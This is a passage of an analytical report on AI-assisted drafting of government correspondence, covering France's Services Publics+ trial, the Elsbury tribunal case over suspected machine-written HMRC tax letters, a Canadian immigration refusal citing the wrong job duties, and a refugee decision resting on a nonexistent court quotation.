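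The official description of editing changed slightly. According to the launch release, officials "would" modify the replies. According to the 2025 release, they could modify, add to or delete the suggestions before approving them, and DITP said they remained in control of the content. Neither release reports how many drafts went out unchanged. That figure would show how much of the correspondence officials were still writing, and the software could easily calculate it by comparing each draft with the reply sent.

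Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) report that the tool was still in use in April 2026, in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report by three state inspectorates. They repeat the directorate's 2025 figures for reply times and usefulness. Their main text describes software that suggests wording, but their summary credits the faster replies to a tool for searching documents. They also found that French public bodies rarely measure what they gain from AI, and they recommend involving users in the evaluation.

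Huron (2025), in *Careful use of AI in French public administrations*, takes a less favourable view of the Services Publics+ trial. The abstract lists it among experiments that "have not had the same positive effects" as a finance ministry project, which automated three of the four stages in handling parliamentary amendments. The government's figures cannot settle the disagreement because they do not separate the tool's effect from other differences between the two sets of replies.

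A British standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each significant algorithmic tool, with entries for the model, the data, the human oversight and the risks. A record like that for the French tool would at least have identified the model.

DITP (2026) ran a fuller evaluation of a different tool, a general AI assistant for officials, using repeated questionnaires and focus groups involving 33 people. At the finance ministries, 1,359 officials answered the first questionnaire and 465 answered the last. If people who disliked the assistant were more likely to stop answering, the final results would be too favourable.

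Since December 2024 the transformation directorate has also offered public bodies AI summaries of the comments. The gendarmerie and the family benefits fund were among the first four to use them. Software may therefore process a complaint twice, to draft the reply and to summarise it for managers, and the official who approves the draft may be the only person who reads the complaint in full. Maurel, a member of the National Assembly, mentions this use of AI in a written question to the minister, *Risques de l'utilisation de l'IA dans les décisions administratives*. Maurel accepts that efficiency gains justify such projects but finds several aspects of them problematic.

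### Replies that people know a machine helped to write

Users of Services Publics+ learn that AI helped with their reply. Researchers have studied how such knowledge affects people, though mostly outside government.

The closest experiment to official correspondence is *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), in which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch studied model-written replies from legislators to constituents. They found that people may receive such replies well if a human oversees them, but that a badly performing tool can damage confidence in the legislator. A letter to a legislator often asks for an opinion or an explanation, much like a comment on the French site. People may be less forgiving of a poor reply when it concerns their own money.

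In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a situation they were dealing with and received a response. AI responses made them feel more heard than responses from other people did, but they felt less heard if they were told that a response came from AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People rated responses as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Their ratings fell if they suspected, without being told, that the human had used AI.

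Rubin and colleagues found that responses expressing shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect. This suggests that an office which labels its letters as machine-written has little to gain from adding sympathy, because readers discount it. It also suggests that leaving off the label is not safe either, since some readers will guess. British taxpayers have already suspected machine authorship from style alone. But the participants in these studies were looking for emotional support, while the man who owes €640 mainly wants to know whether he has to pay.

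The French results do not quite fit this research, because users rated the labelled replies as more useful than those written without AI. The shorter wait may have outweighed any effect of the label. People may also judge usefulness differently from empathy, and a reply about opening hours does not need much empathy.

DINUM's guide now includes general rules on telling recipients about the use of AI, although it has no regulatory force. Officials need not mention AI if it only reworded or corrected their own text. If it produced the content of a letter, they must say so, even if they edited the draft. For letters to the public, the guide recommends a phrase meaning "content partly generated by an AI and checked by an official". The rules are less clear for emails. In the guide's example, officials must mention AI if it contributed to a decision, but not if it only helped with rewording. Many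 replies fall between these two cases because a model supplies the content but no decision is made.

The recommended wording also includes the claim that an official checked the content, which is untrue if the official only glanced at the first line before sending the reply.

### Friendliness and authority

*The formality effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2024) found in field experiments with tens of thousands of United States residents that formal government communications were more effective than friendly ones at getting people to act. Experts had predicted the opposite, and many people who write for governments also assume that a friendly letter works better. Further online experiments indicated that readers took formality as a sign that a message was credible and important.

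This does not conflict with the evidence for plain language, because a sentence can be both formal and plain, as in "You must pay £60 by 3 April." "Just a quick reminder about that £60!" is just as easy to read, but a reader could reasonably mistake it for a scam.

Writing tools can make messages friendlier without anyone intending it. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a topic by text message, some of them with suggested replies they could send with a tap. The suggestions made people's language more positive, and partners felt closer and rated each other more cooperative. But people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions.

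These findings raise the possibility that a drafting assistant's default warmth makes official letters less effective. This is still conjecture, because Linos and colleagues compared letters that people had designed, and the tool in the messaging study offered short phrases, not whole letters. An office could test it cheaply by sending half of its payment reminders in the model's default tone and half in a formal one, keeping the amount, deadline and instructions the same, and counting the payments from each group.

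### Do the letters become more alike?

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays without a model, with GPT-3 (trained only to predict text), or with InstructGPT (which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback). Essays written with InstructGPT were, on average, more similar to others on the same topic than essays written without help, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. The parts that people typed themselves stayed just as varied, so the added similarity came mainly from the model's text.

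The result is relevant to drafting assistants because they use models with this kind of further training. It also suggests that the amount of editing matters a great deal, since an official who writes half the letter adds variety that would be missing if she approved the draft unchanged.

Help from a model can also pull people towards one group's way of writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on cultural subjects such as food and festivals. Some had a model that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians', and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. Public bodies in many countries write to people whose ideas of politeness differ from those in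 a model's training data, so an apology in a Californian style may seem effusive to a reader in Lyon.

Both studies started from writing that was naturally varied. An office that already relies on templates has less variety to lose, and a model that refers to the details of each message could make the office's letters more varied. Neither study measured this in official correspondence.

### When sameness is fair and when it misleads

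In the foreword to the French guide, the minister David Amiel writes that AI must not standardise the service citizens receive, and that the strength of public service lies partly in judgement and listening. But officials who each choose their own tone may treat citizens unequally. For *Racial discrimination in local public services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States. Senders with white-sounding names got a reply 72% of the time, almost four percentage points more often than senders with black-sounding names. Replies to senders with black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial.

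That is direct evidence that uneven tone does harm, and it is stronger than any of the evidence that even tone does. A drafting assistant that is equally courteous to everyone would help the people who now get less courtesy. Anonymising messages, as the French trial did, also keeps the model from reacting to a name, although spelling and phrasing can still reveal something about the writer.

The case against uniform warmth is strongest for refusals. Here is a fictional reply of a familiar kind to the man who owes €640 and has asked the office to let him off:

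> Thank you for taking the time to share your experience. We are truly sorry for the frustration this has caused, and we understand how stressful it must have been. We have looked carefully into your situation. While we are unable to waive the repayment at this stage, your feedback is important to us and will help us improve.

The refusal takes up half a sentence, and "at this stage" gives him a reason to wait and see. He doesn't learn why the office refused or how to challenge the refusal. If the office had the power to decide whether to waive the debt, this friendly note may be a decision letter without reasons.

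The third sentence may also be false. The model had the man's message and perhaps some policy lines, and nothing in them showed that anyone had looked into his situation. It wrote the sentence because replies to complaints usually contain one like it. If nobody did look, the sentence is made up, and an official is less likely to catch it than a made-up court ruling because it sounds like ordinary politeness. Human clerks have sent the same assurance for decades, not always truthfully, but a clerk knows whether she opened the file.

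A better reply would have taken the official a few more minutes:

> We will not waive the €640. You told us on 4 March that you had moved, but we did not record it until 6 August, and until then we paid you at the higher rate for your old address. That was too slow, and I am sorry. We can waive a repayment only if it would cause hardship, and you have not told us that it would. If it would, please send us your last three bank statements by 30 September. You can also appeal against this decision, and the enclosed sheet explains how.

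This version also apologises, but for something specific. A language model could have written it if the official had supplied the dates, the hardship rule and the reason the rule did not help him. Some offices prefer vague apologies because they worry about admitting liability. In England and Wales they have had less reason to worry since 2006, when Parliament legislated that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

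An office can tell the model not to mention any check that isn't in the official's notes. This should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. One of DINUM's sample instructions, for summarising a staff circular, tells the model not to invent rules or alter their legal meaning, and the guide still recommends that a legal or personnel specialist read the result.

The first reply clearly buries the refusal. It is not known how often real readers miss a refusal in a letter like that, or fail to appeal because it sounded as if someone had already reconsidered the case. The experiments on sympathy measured how people felt about a response, not whether they understood that the answer was no.

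An office could run a small test of whether its replies address the particular complaints. It could take ten complaints and their replies, remove names, reference numbers and standard passages such as appeal rights, which ought to be the same for everyone, and ask someone from another team to match them up. Random guessing gets one pair right on average. If the colleague does little better than that, the replies are not answering the particular complaints, even if they are kindly worded.

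## British tax letters suspected of being machine-written

Unlike users of the French site, companies claiming a British tax relief did not know whether AI had helped write the letters they received. By late 2023 some of their advisers suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, was using a language model to write them. One adviser spent nearly 20 months getting a tribunal to make HMRC answer the question, but the answer did not settle who or what had written the letters.

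### What made advisers suspicious

The relief rewards companies for spending on research and development (R&D), either by cutting their tax bill or by paying them cash. The cash attracts fraud, and HMRC officers have to judge whether a project sought a real advance in a field they may know nothing about. *R&D tax relief* (Sharpe, 2024) reports that HMRC considered roughly 75% of small claims non-compliant. HMRC's chief executive later told MPs that all but a small proportion of those companies were due some relief.

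Thomas Elsbury founded a business that specialises in research and development tax relief. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), claimants and advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and long dashes, which he took as signs of AI. Some letters were convincingly argued but did not fit the facts of the claim, and others were nonsensical. Elsbury wondered whether officers were typing instructions such as "reject with reasons" into a chatbot.

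The companies could not easily ask whether a machine had written their letters, because most small claims went to a unit that used a shared email address and gave no officer's name, so several officers might deal with one case. The unit also handled any challenge to a claim entirely in writing. Many of its letters were enquiries, not decisions, so the duty to give reasons hardly applied to them. But a company can give up a valid claim if answering such a letter costs too much.

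### Elsbury's request and the tribunal's decision

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 entitles people to ask whether a public authority holds recorded information and, unless an exemption applies, to receive it. On 14 December 2023 Elsbury asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used language models. He also asked which models it used, how it protected taxpayers' data, what rules it had on human oversight and what it planned to do next.

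HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm tax collection. It repeated this in May after an internal review. In September, while the Information Commissioner was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC said instead that it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. A policy forbidding chatbots, or a plan for a future tool, would also have fallen within the request, so HMRC's first answer was not an admission that it used a model.

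The Commissioner upheld the new position in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), without investigating whether HMRC held the information. The argument was that if HMRC said yes, fraudsters would look for ways to avoid detection, and if it said no, they would conclude that they did not need to. Keeping them unsure would deter them. This argument is reasonable for software that selects suspicious claims but weaker for software that only writes letters. Even then, a fraudster who knew that a model read the claims could write a claim to mislead it.

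The tribunal allowed Elsbury's appeal in August 2025. It held that HMRC could not take back what it had twice confirmed, saying that doing so was "like trying to force the genie back in its bottle". It also found that HMRC had not supported its submissions about the risk of fraud with evidence. The panel put its detailed reasoning on that risk in an annex that it initially kept confidential, so readers of the public decision could not check it.

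In case it was wrong on the law, the panel also weighed the public interest. Elsbury had told it that annual claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 to 66,000, while the share HMRC challenged had risen from 2–5% to around 20%. He knew of small businesses that had repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000, with interest, to avoid the cost of arguing. The panel thought it plausible that the fall was due as much to genuine claimants being discouraged as to fraudsters being deterred. It also found that HMRC's silence reinforced the belief that officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, and so discouraged more claims.

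That evidence came from one side only. Elsbury has a commercial interest in the relief, and the Commissioner neither attended the hearing nor challenged what he said. Later figures are consistent with his account but do not prove it. Ingham (2026) reports in *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent* that claims fell by 17% in 2024–25 while the total relief rose by 5% to £8.2 billion. The average claim therefore grew by about a quarter. This could have happened because small companies were giving up on claiming, but also because HMRC was stopping weak small claims, or because the government had meanwhile made the relief less generous to most small companies and added a compulsory form. Small firms in a survey reported in *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) linked their cuts in R&D spending to the crackdown as a whole, which began before anyone complained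 about AI.

### What HMRC disclosed

The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to state, for each part of the request, whether it held the information, and then either to supply it or to give a legal ground for refusing. Some headlines suggested a broader order. City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions* reported that the Commissioner had decided not to appeal and that HMRC was considering its next steps. HMRC then answered the request, so it appears not to have appealed either.

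Cattell (2025), in *HMRC's plans for AI*, relays the Financial Times' account of the reply, in which HMRC said that the R&D team did not use generative AI in its work on claims, and that "This technology was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used it without authorisation. *What's the issue with HMRC's use of AI* (2025), by the accountancy firm Monahans, reports a similar allegation from whistleblowers, who said that some officers had used language models to help assess claims and that the practice had stopped. Monahans doesn't identify the whistleblowers or describe any evidence, so the allegation deserves little weight. According to Azets' *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, the reply showed that the R&D team was part of HMRC's plans for AI but gave no details about limiting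 informal use.

None of this establishes that a model wrote any of the letters. HMRC's denial covers what it had approved and what the team did officially, but an officer could have used a model through a web browser without approval. The tribunal did find that the correspondence "indicates use of AI", but it based that finding on unchallenged evidence, in a case about whether HMRC had to answer a question.

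R&D caseworkers now have access to a language model. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) record that all staff who have completed AI training can use Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to support human decisions but not to replace them. HMRC was also testing a program that summarises claim documents, but only on cases where compliance work was finished. The small-business unit's campaigns team had stopped opening new cases, and HMRC was moving the work to specialist teams in which caseworkers keep their own cases. That should help with the complaint about anonymous letters, whether a person or a model writes them.

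### How much style proves about authorship

American spelling and long dashes have ordinary explanations. An officer's word processor may be set to US English, and many programs automatically turn two hyphens into a dash. How much these signs prove depends on how often they appear in letters written without a model, and on how many letters come from a model overall.

If officers drafted one letter in ten with a model, and a suspicious spelling or dash appeared in 60% of those letters and 15% of the others, then 60 machine-drafted letters and 135 ordinary ones in every 1,000 would have the sign. A letter with the sign would have a 31% chance of being machine-drafted, even though the sign is four times as common in machine-drafted letters. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 64%. These figures are made up, and the real ones for HMRC are unknown. It is also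 harder to draw conclusions from Elsbury's sample, because people are more likely to show an adviser a letter that already looks odd.

Generic answers that miss the point of a claim are a more serious fault, but they are even weaker evidence that a machine wrote the letter. In *R&D tax relief crackdown deterring genuine claims, Institute warns* (2023), the Chartered Institute of Taxation (CIOT) complained that the "volume compliance" approach HMRC had adopted in late 2022 involved frequent challenges, standardised letters and almost no conversation. CIOT's letter to HMRC (2023) noted that the department had admitted to "teething problems" with the approach. Sharpe quotes a House of Lords report of January 2023 that described criticism of poorly focused questions and of officers who ignored information already in the claim. ChatGPT had then been public for about two months, so it can hardly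 have caused practices that witnesses had already complained about.

Sharpe also saw letters with stock paragraphs that still referred to a different taxpayer, which happens when someone copies an old letter and forgets to change the name. Templates and inexperienced staff could explain most of what Elsbury's contacts noticed. In Tax Journal's *HMRC correcting returns to remove R&D claims*, a tax investigations specialist says HMRC acknowledged that its letters removing claims from tax returns had been lacking, and promised to include more on why it thought a claim was wrong. At the March 2026 forum, someone asked why enquiry letters still opened with questions that the claim form had clearly answered. HMRC replied that this was not the level of service it expected from caseworkers.

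Style can also fail to reveal machine writing, because an officer can ask a model for British spelling and delete the dashes in a few seconds. In *AI in HMRC*, the accountant Shirley (2025) reveals after the opening paragraphs that AI wrote them. They contain long dashes but use British spelling, so Elsbury's signs conflict. They also wrongly state that the tribunal revealed HMRC's use of AI to assess and reject claims. Readers could find this error by checking the tribunal's decision, but not from the punctuation. Shirley's own part of the article then treats HMRC's use of AI as established.

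Better evidence would come from records, such as the instructions officers typed, the drafts they received and the logs of which programs they used. Freedom of information requests can obtain such records if they exist. Linklaters' *UK's HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI* takes the Elsbury case as a sign that people can find out whether an official used generative AI. That seems optimistic, given how long Elsbury waited and that an authority may hold no record of what an officer did on a private phone.

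HMRC has been more willing to answer questions about its general practice. It told a software firm that it had trained 25,549 employees to use Copilot as of December 2025, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*. Members of Parliament can also question ministers. In February 2025, while HMRC was still refusing to confirm or deny anything to Elsbury, a Treasury minister told Parliament that the department had used more "traditional" AI over the previous year, for purposes such as predicting who would struggle to pay a debt (Murray, 2025, *Revenue and Customs*). Neither reply would help a company find out who wrote a particular letter.

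### Does the recipient need to know?

If an officer used a model to draft a refusal, and the reasons in it are correct and are the ones she acted on, it is not obvious that the company has lost anything by not knowing about the model.

Officials do not normally tell people that a letter came from a template or that a colleague drafted it, and the duty to give reasons does not require them to. Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation* points to a 2020 law that lets HMRC carry out its functions by any means, including computers, so using a model does not by itself make a letter unlawful. If the refusal is wrong, the company can appeal to a tax tribunal, which will examine the claim for itself. A notice about AI could lead the company to attack the software in that appeal instead of explaining its research. Readers may also trust a sound letter less because of the label, as they did in the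 experiments on sympathy, and they will stop reading the label once nearly every letter carries one.

One argument for telling companies that a model was involved is that they have only the letter and cannot see whether its reasons are sound. A model can easily produce a persuasive letter. Shirley asked Copilot for one report explaining why certain assets qualified for a tax allowance and another explaining why the same assets did not. Both cited legislation, case law and HMRC's own manuals, and Shirley found them equally compelling. A company that knows a model was involved has reason to check the citations and ask what the officer herself concluded. The right of appeal is not much use to a business with £5,000 at stake, which may repay the money because the letter sounds authoritative.

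Companies also have an interest in where their information goes. A claim may describe an invention the company has not yet patented. Elsbury told the Financial Times, according to City AM, that some claims may include details of weapons systems developed for the Ministry of Defence. If an officer pastes such a claim into a public chatbot, even a well-reasoned letter does not undo the harm.

*HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that HMRC expects developers of tax software to be transparent about the AI in their products, and that it is due to gain powers, expected to apply in 2027, to inspect the software and automated processes behind taxpayers' figures. In fairness, taxpayers could reasonably ask for some openness in return. Their position differs slightly from HMRC's, because they work out their own figures and HMRC has to check them.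 But tribunals check HMRC only in the few cases that reach them.

Whether it is acceptable for an officer to use a model depends largely on what she asks it to do. Shirley thinks it is arguably legitimate to ask whether a claim is valid, if a specialist reviews the answer, and much more sinister to ask for a letter denying the claim. Under the duty to give reasons, the first request could easily be the worse one, because it hands the model part of the judgement. An officer who has already decided to refuse can fairly ask for a letter setting out the grounds she supplies. An article in Tax Adviser warns that if AI made discretionary tax decisions, such as the size of some penalties, it would become the primary decision-maker in a system built around human officers.

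The worst way for an officer to use a chatbot is to ask it for a refusal letter without supplying any grounds. A company has a strong claim to know that this happened, much stronger than its claim to know that software corrected the spelling. A general notice that AI helped with a letter, like the one Canadian immigration officials have used, would not tell the company which of the two occurred. The French guide's distinction between rewording and supplying content is more useful to the reader, but it depends on officers admitting how they used the software, and an officer who used a chatbot without permission is unlikely to add a notice about it.

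## A Canadian refusal that described the wrong job

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused an application for permanent residence from Kémy Adé, a French health scientist, on the grounds that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties described in the refusal letter were not hers. A notice at the bottom of the letter disclosed that AI had been involved, so Adé, unlike the British companies, did not have to guess.

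### What is known about the letter

Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University and was working at McMaster University in Canada as a post-doctoral research fellow and guest teacher. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) described her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, points out that Adé had never done any of this work or claimed to have done it.

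The Toronto Star broke the story in March. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Star's description of the notice. According to the notice, generative AI had supported the processing of the application, an officer had "verified" all the generated content, and the AI "was not used to make or recommend a decision". The Star believed this was the first refusal in which the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI.

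A fuller summary, Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), gets Adé's nationality wrong in the headline but includes comments from both sides. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said that "it hallucinated my client's job description". That is an inference, since he also said he would love to see what the officer saw and so had evidently not seen it. The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making process. In its reported reply, the department did not explain where the robot panels came from.

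Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Reopening it gave Adé another chance, but was not an approval or an admission that a model had made the mistake. Neither Powell nor Peoples Gazette reports a new decision.

### Where the wrong duties could have come from

Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, gives a more ordinary explanation. Canada's official classification of occupations gives each job a code and a description of its usual duties. According to the site, the department had used a completely different code from the one on Adé's application. If so, a model or a person could have taken the duties from the description of the wrong occupation without inventing anything. That would explain why the list sounds like a real job, but not who or what picked the wrong code.

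The duties could also have come from another applicant's file, much as some British tax letters contained paragraphs about a different taxpayer. The department would then also have a privacy problem. The explanations have different consequences for the department's claim that AI played no part in the decision.

| Possible cause | Did AI stay out of the decision? | What is wrong with the letter |
|---|---|---|
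| A model invented the duties in a summary, and the officer relied on it | No. It supplied the fact that led to the refusal. | It gives the real ground, which is false. |
| The officer refused on some other ground, and a model invented the duties while drafting the letter | Yes | It hides the real ground behind a false one. |
| A person entered the wrong code, and a model turned it into a list of duties that the officer relied on | Not entirely. It passed on a human mistake. | It gives the real ground, which is false. |
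| A person copied the duties from another file | Yes | It gives a false ground, and may reveal information about someone else. |

The public evidence does not show which of these happened, but records of the program's inputs and outputs probably would, if the department kept them.

### Can the notice be true?

The officer needed a rule and a finding of fact to refuse Adé. The rule was that an applicant's duties must match the experience she claims, and the finding was that Adé wired control circuits. Once the officer accepted that finding, there was little left to decide. If a model supplied it, the model would have settled the case without explicitly recommending a refusal.

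If a model invented the duties and the department refused Adé because of them, the notice's last claim, that AI played no role in the decision, is true only in a very narrow sense. The department could defend the claim by saying that the officer refused her for another reason and the model only worded the letter, but then the letter did not give her that reason.

The claim that an officer verified the content is doubtful on any of these explanations, since anyone who compared the letter with Adé's application should have noticed the difference. The claim could still have been honest, because an officer who checked the letter against a machine-written summary, or against the description of the wrong occupation, would have found that they agreed. The notice, at least as the Star reported it, does not mention what the officer compared the content with.

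The department published its first AI strategy in the same month as the refusal. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists "creating summaries" and "producing documents" among everyday administrative tasks, which it classes as low-risk and "not part of the decision-making process". Under that classification, a program that summarised Adé's duties would not have counted as part of the decision, however the officer used the summary. The department also promises in the strategy to rigorously validate AI-generated information against reliable sources, and the obvious source for Adé's duties was her application.

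IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister dated 12 February, relies on the same division. According to the note, the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". The note also lists generative AI for creating summaries among the technologies in use, and announces an internal chatbot, IRCC Assistant, to help staff with writing, summarising and analysis. These statements are consistent if staff use generative AI to summarise only policy papers and similar documents, but hard to reconcile if they use it to summarise applicants' evidence. Nothing public shows whether anyone used the chatbot on Adé's file.

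Canadian officials have long treated approvals and refusals differently. In a written answer published by openparliament.ca (2024), the government told Parliament that automated systems make positive decisions on some routine applications and flag risk factors that an officer may then investigate. IRCC's *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025) states that officers make refusals on "their own independent assessment". This protects applicants from automated refusal, but it offers less protection when the officer is assessing an inaccurate summary.

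Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer writing in the month of the refusal, argues that the department can no longer say its tools merely "assist", because case summaries, refusal templates and risk indicators structure the information an officer sees. Cobbe and colleagues made the same point about decisions in general. Still, a summary isn't necessarily part of a decision. A summary of an applicant's travel dates may have no effect on the result, but a summary of her duties decides the case if the only question is whether the duties match.

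### Earlier arguments over Chinook

Adé could have asked the Federal Court for judicial review. She would not have needed to prove that a model had caused the error, because the court had already held in an earlier case that the use of AI was irrelevant. The software in that case apparently contained no AI.

*Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court case, concerned an Iranian man who wanted a work permit to set up a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him. The refusal letter contained only the conclusion that he might not leave Canada at the end of his stay, and the detailed reasons were in the officer's notes. His business plan projected a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of any potential clients.

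Haghshenas argued that the decision had been made by an AI program called Chinook, and that it could not be considered reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had "assembled" some of the input, but held that the court had to assess the decision's reasonableness "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", because anything else would "elevate process over substance". He found the officer's doubts about the business plan reasonable and dismissed the case.

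According to the department, Chinook uses no AI. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that shows an applicant's information in one view. A sample study in 2020 found that it made overseas offices 18–30% more efficient. In the briefing, the department complains that judges keep linking Chinook to AI, but it also welcomes the ruling in *Haghshenas*, Canada's leading case on AI in immigration decisions, in which the judge made that link.

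This makes the case a weaker guide to language models. A spreadsheet that displays what is already in the file can leave something out or give it too much prominence, but it does not normally invent facts about the applicant. Justice Brown did not have to consider a program that invents them. His principle still works for Adé, because an invented fact can make a decision unreasonable wherever it came from. But *Haghshenas* is poor authority for the broader idea that courts should never care how an officer's information was prepared.

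Other applicants have succeeded by challenging the reasons for their refusals. In *Mehrara* (2024), the department had refused study permit and visa applications with the help of a later version of Chinook. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, reports that Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the decision-maker had not engaged with the applicants' detailed evidence. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the software. Karas observes that general challenges to automation have mostly failed, partly because applicants have to prove what a tool did and rarely have the information they need.

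### Applying *Vavilov* to the letter

No court has ruled on Adé's refusal, but the *Vavilov* standard can still be applied to what the press reported. Under that standard, the reasons must be coherent and fit the facts and the law.

1. **The reasons.** In immigration cases, these include the officer's notes as well as the letter. Adé's notes are not public. They may repeat the wrong duties, or they may describe the right job and give another ground. If they give another ground, the department would have to explain why it had told her something else.

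2. **The logic.** A court asks whether the reasoning "adds up", and taken by itself, Adé's letter does. Someone who spends her days building robot panels has not gained experience as a medical researcher. A supervisor who read only the letter would have had no reason to object.

3. **The facts.** Here the letter fails. Judges do not normally reweigh evidence, which is why Justice Brown left the officer's view of the lift business alone. But nobody would have to reweigh anything for Adé. On the reported facts, her application contained no evidence that she had ever wired a control circuit.

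4. **The law.** The officer had to compare Adé's duties with the experience she claimed. Having compared a different set of duties, the officer never applied the rule to her at all.

5. **Her evidence.** The reasons must deal with the main points an applicant raises, and Adé's main point was that she worked as a researcher. Courts presume that an officer has read the whole file unless the contrary is shown. A letter that gets the applicant's profession wrong is good evidence of the contrary.

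6. **The importance of the mistake.** A challenger has to show that a flaw is central enough to make the decision unreasonable. A wrong date of employment might not be. In Adé's case the mismatch of duties was the reported reason for refusal, and without the invented duties there was no mismatch.

A court would therefore very probably have quashed the refusal and sent the application back to another officer, unless the notes contained something quite different from the letter. The department might have argued that Adé was ineligible for some other reason, but under *Vavilov* a court would not normally have upheld the decision on that ground.

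The process may also have been unfair. *Haghshenas* quotes earlier rulings under which an officer who doubts the accuracy of an applicant's information may have to ask about it before refusing. Those rulings concern temporary work permits, for which the standard of fairness is low, and they do not require officers to warn applicants about every weakness in an application. But if an officer believed that a researcher at McMaster was assembling robot panels, the officer had good reason to write to her about it before refusing.

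None of these steps depends on who or what wrote the letter. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes Cassandra Fultz of the firm DF Immigration, who often sees refusals that dismiss the purpose of a trip in one stock sentence without mentioning the evidence. Fultz thinks it hardly matters whether a person or a program produced the sentence if it fails the *Vavilov* standard.

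### A quotation that nobody could find

The Federal Court took the same approach later in the year, in a case where the author was probably human. Dezso Horvath, from Hungary, received refugee status in Canada in 2016. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) recounts that in 2022 the border agency learned of a Hungarian arrest warrant against him for harassment, reportedly of a former partner. Horvath said he had known nothing about the case and that the Hungarian police force he used to work for had invented it in retaliation.

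The Refugee Protection Division, part of the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), took away his status in December 2024. The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed a "serious non-political crime" before they were admitted as refugees, so the result depended on whether harassment was serious enough. The member deciding the case quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be such a crime.

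The sentence had no citation, and the court could not find it in any of its rulings. The minister's lawyer admitted that he had also noticed the problem, but called it a typing error. Justice Grant did not accept that explanation. On 3 November 2026 he set the decision aside and sent the case to a different decision-maker.

Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, quotes Justice Grant's explanation of why this mistake mattered. The member had attributed a quotation to what appeared to be a "phantom" decision and used it to answer the pivotal question in the case. Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come into existence and, more importantly, could not tell what part it had played in the member's reasoning. Forgetting to cite a real ruling would have been "inconsequential", and an accurate paraphrase of settled case law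 without a reference would not have worried him much either.

The reasons were flawed however the quotation arose. Either the member relied on the sentence, in which case the decision rested on a ruling that did not exist, or the member reached the conclusion some other way, which the decision did not explain. The member also ignored the sentence Horvath had reportedly received, 180 hours of community work, when assessing how serious the offence was. Justice Grant weighed the errors together, so the case does not establish that one quotation from a nonexistent ruling is always enough.

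Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, does not believe that a chatbot wrote the sentence, though many people who read about the case will have assumed so. Nobody raised the question in the proceedings. Ivanyi told Mach that the Division had probably misunderstood the large amount of case law the government gave it, and he put the false reference down to carelessness. He had no obvious reason to protect the Division. His opinion does not prove that no one used AI, but it is a useful warning against treating invented material as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

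The IRB told Mach that it directs its members "not to use artificial intelligence tools" to decide cases or write their decisions. Its *Practice notice* allows people who appear before it to use AI for some documents if they declare it and name a person who has checked the content and the authenticity of any rulings cited. They may not use it to write an asylum seeker's account of what happened. If Ivanyi is right, the instruction to members would not have helped his client, because a person can misquote a ruling without any software. A requirement that someone look up every quotation before the decision goes out would have caught the mistake whether a person or AI made it.

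### When the origin of the mistake still matters

A court can quash a letter without knowing how a false statement got into it, but the department needs to know. Quashing Adé's refusal would have fixed one case, which might be enough if an officer typed the wrong code once. But if a program regularly matches researchers to electrical trades, other people have received similar letters, and some of them will have given up or missed the short deadline for going to court.

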